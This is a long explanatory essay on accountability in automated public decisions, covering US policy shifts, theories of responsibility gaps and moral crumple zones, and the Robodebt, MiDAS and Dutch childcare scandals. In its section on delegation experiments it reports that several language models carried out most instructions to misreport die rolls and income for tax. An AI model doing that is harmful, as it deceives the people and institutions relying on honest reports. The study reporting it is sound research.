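| Choosing a human instead of the system | Yes, where appropriate | Required where practicable | Not among the minimum practices |
| Human review or appeal afterwards | Yes | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Human oversight of the system | Yes, especially in sensitive fields | Required | Required |

The new government dropped much of the earlier policy, including the option to choose a person beforehand, but kept human review after a decision. Under the Blueprint, an American in Leila's position could have asked for a person from the start, while under the 2025 instructions the system may refuse her first and a person reviews the refusal if she appeals. The new instructions also replaced the categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with a single category, "high-impact" AI, dropping the word "rights" from the label but keeping many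 of the duties. Both the old and new instructions let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement for a particular system.

America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy, contains no principle of human alternatives. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to give language models to all employees whose work could benefit from them. The older concern partly remains in its passage on research, which acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where "lives are at stake". But the Action Plan treats this as a technical problem that research may solve, whereas the Blueprint gave people a claim against the system.

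The most prominent federal document of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a set of voluntary commitments from September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These checks on AI developers may make models safer, but they do not help someone refused by a federal agency's automated system. That person's protection depends on the 2025 instructions, which gave agencies a year to comply and which another administration could replace as quickly as this one replaced the earlier instructions.

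### Does the language limit anything?

Critics think that the talk of human control mainly serves to make AI acceptable, and they can cite policy texts in which reassurance is openly part of the purpose. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* put trust first among their principles because "without trust, innovation and adoption will stagnate". The OECD recommendation describes trustworthiness as "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI".

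*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that these very different governments told nearly the same story. They all said that AI is coming whatever anyone does, that the country needs it to compete, and that the future is uncertain, so the nation's leaders must step in. A government that has told this story can discuss how to introduce AI but hardly whether to, and the funding that follows helps to make the prediction come true. On this account, a promise of human oversight is part of deciding how to introduce AI, and by then it is too late to question whether a machine should decide housing benefit claims at all.

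More recently, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) studied how officials write such texts. For *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, they analysed 22 European strategies, interviewed people about them and sat in on three drafting committees over six months. They found that drafters attach a society's values to AI, tie those values to national identity and everyday life, and then set fear against hope to make action seem urgent. Their observations suggest that drafters do this deliberately, with the wider public in mind as well as other officials. The study supports the claim that governments write to win acceptance, but it did not measure what readers felt or did, so it does not show whether they succeed.

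Another criticism is that the promises are too vague to break. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that policymakers regularly confuse control, which people exercise before or while a system acts, with oversight, which covers governance and checking afterwards. India's committee puts "final control" and "human oversight" in one sentence as if they were one safeguard. For Leila, control would mean that a case worker stops the refusal before it takes effect, whereas oversight might mean that an auditor finds the error two years later, after she has lost the flat. Hardoon (2026), in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, goes further and calls the human backstop, on which nearly every framework relies, increasingly "a fiction". Hardoon's article is an opinion piece, and whether overseers do catch mistakes has to be tested by experiment.

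The critics' best regional example is the Gulf. Albous and colleagues found that all six Gulf governments rely much more on strategies and ethical principles than on binding rules, which speeds up adoption but raises the risk of "ethicswashing", or declaring lofty principles without enforcing them. None of the six had joined the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the only binding agreement in the study's comparison.

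Defenders reply that non-binding language often comes before binding law, and is how governments learn what to legislate. Even Bareis and Katzenbach, who regard corporate ethics guidelines as a way of escaping regulation, accept that such guidelines also help to govern by shaping what people see as the problems of AI. The clearest case is the European Union, whose expert group recommended oversight in 2019. Five years later, the AI Act made that oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. In the United States, agencies had to follow instructions that took much of their vocabulary from a white paper with no legal force.

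China's 2017 development plan already scheduled first steps on ethical norms for 2020 and on AI laws and regulations for 2025, according to *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*. Four months after releasing its first safety framework, TC260 published a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng describes version 3.0 as a benchmark that is not mandatory but that regulators may follow.

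The reply is right about the process, but it proves less than its defenders need. The Chinese standards that Sheehan and Singer describe as already in force deal with labelling AI-generated content, and they judge that controlling politically sensitive material has been the main motive for the country's binding AI rules. The broad right to reject AI from 2021 has not been put into force in the same way. In Washington, the opt-out was binding for about a year and then disappeared. India's committee concluded that the country needs no separate AI law for now, and S. Krishnan, the senior official at the electronics ministry, told the Press Information Bureau (2025) that the focus remains on "using existing legislation wherever possible".

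The wording that has lasted best gives an organisation a definite task, such as reviewing a refusal on appeal or building in a way to override the system. The right to have a person make the initial decision has lasted less well, perhaps because it takes the most staff time.

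## Does delegation weaken human responsibility?

Delegating a decision to an algorithm makes it harder to find one person who can fairly be blamed when the decision goes wrong, and in experiments people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. But an organisation can usually still answer for the result, because it chose to use the system and can correct what the system did. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough.

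### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its best-known form. It has four steps:

1. A person is fairly to blame for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its user can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
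3. Some of the things such machines do cause harm.
4. For some harms, therefore, nobody is fairly to blame.

Matthias argues that an ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, and that an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. Common knowledge can serve as the manual. A man who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because nobody expects candles to explode. Nobody can write such a manual for a learning machine, because its behaviour next month depends on what happens to it this month.

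One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. It might even prove that total waiting time will eventually reach its minimum, though that would not help the executive. The lift learns by trial and error, so even a better engineer could not have prevented every error.

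Some accidents have always been nobody's fault. A technician on Earth might steer a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss. Matthias feared that learning machines would make such cases common, and he thought it unrealistic to expect people to stop using the machines.

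The argument depends mostly on its second step, which fits some systems better than others. Many models that score benefit or credit applications stop learning before the developer releases them, so an agency can test a model on thousands of old claims before it refuses anyone. The agency may still be unable to read what the model has learned, which Matthias also counts as a loss of control. But it can find out that the model wrongly refuses about one claim in fifty, even if it cannot tell that Leila's will be one of them. Much of the dispute is about whether foreseeing that kind of error is enough for blame, or whether somebody must have foreseen the particular one.

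### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four problems.

| Gap | What goes missing | How it could arise in Leila's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who is fairly to blame, because of what they intended, knew or controlled | Nobody at the agency could have predicted or prevented this refusal |
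| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own reasons and actions to one another | The case worker cannot tell Leila why the screen shows "refuse" |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their actions to a forum such as a court or parliament | The agency cannot tell a tribunal how a contractor's software reached the result |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm beforehand | The software team thinks that looking out for back pay is somebody else's job |

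A culpability gap matters partly because it affects everyone else. If people who build and run systems can regularly excuse themselves, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated. Angry people who have no one they can rightly blame may also look for a scapegoat.

Companies and government departments created culpability gaps long before they had AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI adds to the problem by bringing more people into each decision and making the result harder to explain.

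*Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence*, a 2022 article, doubts that "responsibility" is a useful term here, because it obscures how complicated the moral situations are. The objection has some force, since Leila needs to know who will explain the refusal, who can change it and who will repay her, and these may be three different people. But it is a reason to use the four categories to ask more specific questions about responsibility, rather than drop the term.

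### Many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and described four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her argument to machine learning. On this account, blaming someone for a harm requires showing that the person caused it and that the act was faulty. The first barrier is that many people contribute to a system, which makes it hard to show who caused the harm. The second is that developers treat bugs as inevitable, which makes it hard to show that anyone's work was faulty. The third is that people blame the computer itself, and the fourth is that software companies use their terms of service to disclaim liability.

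Many people contributed to the refusal of Leila's claim. The legislature left "monthly income" undefined, an analyst chose to use the latest month, her employer paid the arrears in a lump sum, and a manager allowed ninety seconds per claim. Each could honestly say that their own part was reasonable and that they had not caused the refusal.

Loi and Spielkamp describe how the duty to explain can fall on the person who understands least. In their example, a public servant in human resources rates job applicants with software that does not suit the post. Her managers have trained her badly, given her little time and encouraged her to use the software for everything. She can give her reasons truthfully, but they are bad because she does not know the software's limits. A rejected candidate may be entitled to an explanation from the public servant's department, but not from the managers who created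 these conditions, nor perhaps from the developer.

When work is split between people, a problem can also end up with nobody responsible for it. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) contrasts the analyst, who builds a system from general rules, with the decision-maker, who knows the exceptions from experience. Each may believe that a difficult case belongs to the other. The paper's running example is a delivery route. A person planning it by hand usually leaves some slack, which an algorithm that minimises distance removes. Drivers may suffer as a result, although neither the analyst nor the manager decided that they should work harder. To avoid this, an agency has to decide in advance who handles claims that don't fit the general rules.

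### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, rather than spreading across everyone involved. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish suggests that the operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

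Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They were misled because the control room had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator, and the tank from which they had to infer it stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about a troublesome pipe and chosen not to shut the reactor down. Yet two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline. Even the presidential commission, which found problems throughout the organisation, wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

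In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The driver, who had been watching a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors brought no charges against the company. An operator in the crumple zone is therefore sometimes at fault. Elish objects that attention stops at the operator, when designers, managers and regulators may have had as much control or more. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they show that this happens but not how often.

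The same could happen to Leila's case worker. If a newspaper reported thousands of wrong refusals, the agency could truthfully say that an official had approved every one. A rule requiring human approval may protect the agency better than it protects claimants, unless the official has the time and information to disagree.

### Discretion moves to the designers

The Dutch system of traffic fines, which Bovens and Zouridis studied alongside student grants, shows where the power to decide goes when officials like this disappear. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver might let him off with a warning. If the driver got a ticket and did not pay, a prosecutor reviewed the circumstances and could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could then consider it. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a collection agency's computer sent a fixed fine.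 A person looked at the case only if the driver appealed. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing used to have a chance of a smaller fine, but the new law did not allow this. At first, the agency did not print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

Drivers also benefited, because the fine no longer depended on whether the officer thought they looked sorry. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly once expert systems fully supported them.

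But the discretion the officers lost went to the system's designers, who also decide which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis regard this as political power, closer to making rules than to applying them, and ask who holds the designers accountable for it. This shift is most likely where the law already has an if/then form and a central agency handles thousands of similar cases, so this account fits benefits and fines much better than teaching or nursing.

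John Danaher's 2016 essay *The Threat of Algocracy* extends the worry from officials to citizens. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate partly because people can understand how the state makes them and take part in the process, which an opaque procedure prevents. The Dutch fines suggest a limit to this argument. Anyone can understand a fixed penalty for driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast, and a parliament can debate the amount, but nobody could do the same with a police officer's private judgement. Danaher's objection applies to rules that people cannot read or that the state keeps secret, and automation need not produce either.

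### Do organisations and deployers fill the gap?

Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap point out that organisations have long answered for things that no single member controlled. Cooper and colleagues note that whoever must answer for a harm need not have caused it. A corporate officer, or the government body that bought the system, may have to answer because of their position, money or ability to give an explanation. The Dutch administrative court rejected the student finance agency's software version of the rules on travel expenses without first having to find out which analyst had misread the law.

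People and companies can also volunteer to take responsibility. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) mentions carmakers that have promised to take responsibility for any accident their self-driving cars cause, and a proposal that a person of high enough standing should do the same for autonomous weapons.

This reply deals well with public accountability but less well with culpability. A court can order the agency to pay Leila even if nobody there did anything wrong. But if the complaint is that nobody deserves the blame, pointing out that this was already true in large organisations doesn't help much, because it only shows that the problem is old.

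Another reply, which does address blame, is that the agency chose to use a machine it could not predict. Loi and Spielkamp insist that delegating remains the person's own act, and someone who knowingly exposes others to an unpredictable system puts their interests at risk. She need not foresee the particular harm to be at fault for taking that risk, just as a drunk driver need not foresee which pedestrian he will hit.

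Matthias conceded part of this in his footnotes. He wrote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, although there may be no safer kind to sell. His harder case is a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples in places with no senior pathologist. Its programmers have set it to risk false alarms rather than miss a cancer. Requiring an expert to check each result would be pointless, since the program exists because there is no expert. If everyone knows its limits and it does more good than harm, deploying it is not wrong. Some healthy patients will still receive a terrifying diagnosis, and it is hard to say who is to blame.

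Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Simpson and Müller, who accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a moral problem. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and we still build them. On Simpson and Müller's view, a society may use a risky technology if this lowers the total risk and keeps the risk to each person low, with a failure rate as low as engineers can manage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes a standard of reasonable care can be set. Engineers have such a standard for bridges, but lawyers still disagree about whether anyone can set one for systems whose behaviour emerges from data and from many companies' work.

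### Leila's claim as a test

Suppose the housing agency now decides claims with a model that keeps learning, and the model has learned to treat any sudden rise in income as a reason to refuse. Nobody chose that rule, and nobody knew about it when the model refused Leila's claim. Whether anyone is to blame depends on what the agency did beforehand.

If the agency released the model without testing it, its managers are to blame, even though they could not have predicted that it would refuse her. They are also to blame if they tested it on 10,000 old claims, found that it wrongly refused 200 people, many of them with irregular pay, and released it without a check for such cases. Matthias's argument fails in both cases because the managers controlled the decision to release the model and could foresee the kind of harm it would cause.

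In a third version, the agency was careful. Its case workers had wrongly refused 400 of the same 10,000 people, so the model halved the errors. The agency added a check for irregular pay and kept monitoring the results, but the model learned something new that the check did not catch. Here Matthias seems to be right that nobody is to blame for Leila's refusal. The agency still owes her an explanation and the money, so the gap is only in culpability, and it is temporary. Once her case comes to light, the agency can foresee the next one, and it is to blame for that one if it changes nothing.

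The gap is therefore real but narrow, as long as somebody checks for errors. An agency that never checks can keep claiming that it did not know about them. Preventing this requires treating the failure to check as a fault in itself. Experiments can test how tempting it is to stay ignorant.

### Do people behave worse when they delegate?

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this question. In the first, 597 people watched ten rolls of a die in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by overstating their rolls. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it, using one of three ways of instructing the machine.

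| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | About 95% |
| Told the machine what number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was nearly the same as in the table. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicit people have to be about cheating. Someone who wants to cheat by writing a rule must spell out the lie, for instance that a one counts as a six, whereas with the dial they can ask for profit without saying how to get it. Even writing explicit rules made people less honest than reporting in person, which the researchers had not expected.

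Whether people delegate to a machine or a human seems to make little difference to how honest their instructions are. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a later experiment, participants had to declare income they had earned, with a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they told human agents to declare 85.0% of it and machines to declare 82.9%.

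The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and about 95% in the die experiment. All four are much older than today's leading models, so current rates may differ. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's own instructions reduced cheating the most, but writing such a ban for every task would be laborious.

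These results bear on government in two ways. A minister who tells an agency's system to "reduce overpayments" sets a general goal and never has to say that people with back pay should lose their benefit. A case worker may refuse a bad instruction, so replacing her with software removes an informal check. Both points are extrapolations, because the participants cheated to earn a few cents for themselves, with no colleagues, rules or auditors around them, whereas officials do not usually keep the money they save.

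The experiments also do not show whether people feel less responsible, as Villani feared judges and police officers would. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. In the experiments with written instructions, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. People may therefore behave worse when they delegate, yet still feel uncomfortable about it.

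### Whom do observers blame?

People are willing to blame machines. Lima and colleagues summarise studies in which people blamed algorithms for life-and-death choices, and blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as human judges. After the Three Mile Island accident, the public account blamed the operators instead. This may be because humans were at the controls, but the bail studies did not test that explanation. Blaming either the machine or the operator does little for the person harmed, because a program cannot apologise, pay compensation or lose its job, and an operator often cannot change the system.

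Lima and colleagues think that explanations, which governments often propose as a solution, could make matters worse in some forms. Many systems produce an explanation only after the decision, by naming the factor that counted most or the change that would have altered the result. People may see a system that gives reasons as more like a person who acted on them, and so blame it more and its developers less. They may also blame the person affected by the decision. For example, Leila could receive a letter correctly stating that she would have received the benefit if her March income had been below 2,000 euros. This would suggest that she could have done something about it, although her employer had chosen the date. Lima and colleagues argue this but did not test it experimentally. They would prefer models that people can understand from the start, and binding rules that stop developers from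 passing on the blame.

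## What happened when governments automated decisions about benefits and debts?

In the 2010s, benefit agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people with the help of computer systems. The Australian and Michigan systems followed simple rules, while the Dutch one included a model trained on past cases. People had chosen the harsh or unlawful policy behind each system, usually under pressure to save money or catch fraud. Automation let the agencies apply that policy to far more people and left fewer officials who could notice that it was wrong.

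### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. The tax office has its own earnings figures, which usually cover a longer period. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to compare the two. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the system spread the tax figure evenly over a period, treated the result as the person's fortnightly income, and looked for fortnights in which they had reported less. The person then had to explain the difference or owe a debt.

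Mia, a hypothetical worker, serves food at events for a company that employs her all year. She earns A$1,500 in each of 16 busy fortnights and claims no benefit for them. In each of the ten quiet fortnights, she earns A$200, claims the benefit and reports her pay correctly. In this example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

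| | From Mia's payslips | From averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in a quiet fortnight | A$200 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she should get | A$550 | A$150 |
| Benefit she received | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | Nothing | A$400 |
| Debt over ten quiet fortnights | Nothing | A$4,000 |

Averaging is only reliable for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that this was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. Leila would have received her housing benefit if the agency had averaged her income, so averaging is not wrong in itself. But Australian benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, which an average cannot show.

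Before 2015, officials sometimes averaged income too, but they usually treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and asked the employer for payslips. They handled about 20,000 such cases a year. At its busiest, the automated system sent roughly that many letters a week, and recipients had to find the payslips themselves. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, the scheme pursued supposed overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Someone in Mia's position might have had to find payslips from an employer that no longer existed.

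The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It deducted money from later benefits, seized tax refunds and took money from bank accounts. It also used private debt collectors, as the same court noted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

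The government had several warnings about the error. A tribunal that hears appeals against benefit decisions rejected averaging many times, and the government had legal advice that it was unlawful. Whiteford, who warned about the method in 2017, told the ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". The scheme ended only after recipients took the government to court. In November 2019 the government conceded in one woman's test case that her debt was unlawful, and a class action began the same month.

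Taxpayers have borne most of the consequences. A 2021 settlement provided about A$112 million. The inquiry then revealed evidence for a further claim, misfeasance in public office, which means knowingly or recklessly abusing official power. On 23 June 2026, Justice Jonathan Beach approved another A$548.5 million, with A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because someone in the class action had died. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026). Beach called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration", but the misfeasance claim never went to trial because the parties settled.

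Individuals have faced much lighter consequences. The New Daily (2023) reported that the inquiry put its recommendations for civil and criminal proceedings in a sealed chapter and sent parts of its report to the federal police, the anti-corruption commission and two professional bodies. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. They included two former department heads, whom the commission could no longer punish because they had left.

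### MiDAS

Michigan began making a similar mistake two years before Australia. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) traces it to the 2008 recession. By 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion, and the state's auditor found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could identify suspected fraud, decide the case and collect the money.

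When MiDAS found a discrepancy between what an employer and a claimant had reported, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, if the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS found that she had committed intentional fraud. It reached the same finding if she ticked certain answers, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The program had no way to determine intent. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, and if she didn't pay, the agency took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

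MiDAS also averaged people's earnings. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* describes a woman called Sue, who started a job on Valentine's Day 2014. According to her lawyer, the system divided her pay for January to March by 13 weeks, so she seemed to have been earning while she was still out of work. The agency asked her to repay about US$2,200 in benefits and to pay US$9,000 in penalties.

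CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions and that an examiner review them. An examiner who disagreed with the computer would still have needed a manager's approval. But the agency let MiDAS decide many cases alone, and Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* reports that the state laid off many of its staff. Employees handled other cases, but applied the same decision rules as the computer.

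In 2017 Michigan finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The results, reported in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), allow a comparison of the two routes.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

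Involving an investigator seems to have helped a great deal, although the cases that reached one may already have been different. Nearly half the findings in those cases were still wrong. Accounts of MiDAS often give a higher error rate, 93%, but Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that this figure came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. MiDAS's errors were therefore mostly about intent, which it had no means of judging. Treating an overpayment as fraud was expensive for claimants. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, was told to repay US$7,095 in benefits and pay a further US$28,380 as a penalty. She later filed for bankruptcy. Other claimants lost their homes, according to Carr, and Michigan Public (2017) reported that the state dropped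 criminal charges against 186 people.

Claimants' lawyers and local journalists made the problem public. In July 2015, Kruth's *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* reported advocates' complaints that nobody was overseeing the system. By then the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases, according to a state audit graph that FOX 17 (2016) described. Staff also told the agency's director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, and she had its automatic fraud decisions switched off in August. When the US Department of Labor wrote the next month that an automated system is not allowed to determine fraud, she replied that her staff could find no such limit in the regulations.

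Here too, the state, rather than its officials, paid most of the money. It refunded US$20.8 million after the 2017 review. In 2022, four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could seek damages from the state for breaches of their constitutional right to due process. The agency settled for US$20 million, which about 3,200 people will share, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). They are a small fraction of the people the system accused.

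The director's name had appeared on the questionnaires and fraud notices under the words "authorized by". A colleague testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud, but the District Court could not tell whether he had told her, her predecessor or both. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held both of them immune from the remaining claims. The majority reasoned that the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money, and that no earlier case clearly made such notices unlawful.

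Michigan had reason to fear fraud. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the same agency paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters, according to Bridge Michigan. Checking too little wastes public money, so the failure of MiDAS is a reason to improve fraud checks rather than abandon them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials still investigated benefit claims, but a computer helped choose whom they investigated. The Tax Administration paid childcare benefit to working parents in advance and settled the exact amount later. This payment was separate from the child benefit that computers had long calculated. In 2013, after a gang obtained benefits for Bulgarians who did not live in the country, politicians demanded tougher action. The administration began using a model trained on past files to identify applications likely to contain errors. The riskiest went to officials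 for a manual check.

The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that officials were not told why an application had scored highly. An official reviewed each of these files but could not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. Parents often did not know what they were supposed to have done wrong either.

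The debts became ruinous because of a legal rule unrelated to the model. If a parent could not prove she had paid a small part of the childcare costs herself, the administration reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. A missing receipt for 500 euros could create a debt of 10,000 euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed a more proportionate approach. Officials also labelled many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from an ordinary payment plan.

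People, rather than the model, selected some of the victims. Special anti-fraud teams investigated whole childcare agencies, and in 2014 one team's investigation led officials to stop payments to several hundred families who used the same agency in Eindhoven. That decision treated the families as a group at least as crudely as any algorithm would have.

A lawyer for some of those families, the national ombudsman, two journalists and two members of parliament uncovered the affair over several years. The government has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims and offered each at least 30,000 euros. Families had lost homes and jobs. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed more than 1,100 children of affected parents in care between 2015 and 2020, though the count does not establish that the debts were the reason.

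In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the Tax Administration. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, which is more political accountability than there has been in Australia or Michigan. But the same prime minister led the next government, and prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation of the Tax Administration. The data protection authority fined the Tax Administration 2.75 million euros, but the money stayed within the state.

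### What automation added

A clerk with a calculator would have given Mia the same false debt. Dutch judges endorsed the repayment rule without using any software, and people at the Michigan agency wrote the rule that treated silence as fraud. Catherine Holmes, who led the Australian inquiry, had expected to learn how a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy. In a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she writes that she was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which the scheme had failed the public. Better software would not have fixed an unlawful policy, and might have made it more efficient to enforce.

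Automation let a bad policy reach more people before anyone stopped it. Kohl calculates that MiDAS decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had handled in either of the two previous decades. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from US$3 million to more than US$69 million in about a year. If officials had had to review each case by hand, a mistaken rule would have harmed fewer people in the same time, and the policy would have seemed to save much less money because it needed more staff.

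The systems also worked too fast for anyone to deliberate, and an automated agency can lose track of whether a person decided a case. The record for Kristen Mendyk, who sued alongside Cahoo, shows that MiDAS took her case from open to closed in several seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness nevertheless maintained that an examiner had made the decision.

All three agencies made people prove their innocence, which officials can also do without automation. But automation made this the cheapest way to run the system, because a computer could count a missing reply against someone without the staff needed to collect payslips or judge intent. Letters went to old addresses, and some recipients no longer had their records. In Michigan, an appeal didn't always stop collection. Grant Bauserman appealed on time against a demand for US$19,910, but the agency still seized his tax refund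 six months later. Three months after that, it decided he had owed nothing.

The least visible loss was officials' reluctance to impose harsh penalties. CSG had told the Michigan agency to reverse a culture in which staff avoided finding fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh on claimants. Those employees resembled the human agents who refused to cheat in Köbis and colleagues' experiments. Such reluctance can be unfair, since it depends on which official a claimant gets, and it may let real fraud through. But it is also a sign that a rule is too severe, and the agency lost that sign when MiDAS replaced those employees.

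Automation had one advantage for Robodebt's victims. The system repeated the same error, so lawyers could challenge hundreds of thousands of debts together. If thousands of officials had each misjudged a few cases for different reasons, a class action would have been much harder, and many of the errors might never have been discovered.

### Australia's unfinished response

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of them directly about automated decisions. In one, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework. It said that people affected by an automated decision should have a clear path to a review, departments should explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. In the other, it proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.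 Both recommendations are only to "consider" new laws or institutions, so the government could comply without creating either.

In November 2023 the government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations, some only in principle. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a legal framework from November 2024 to January 2025. Since then, official guidance has gone further than legislation. But the parliamentary drafters' rule about naming a responsible official affects new provisions one at a time, and does not give claimants a common set of rights across government.

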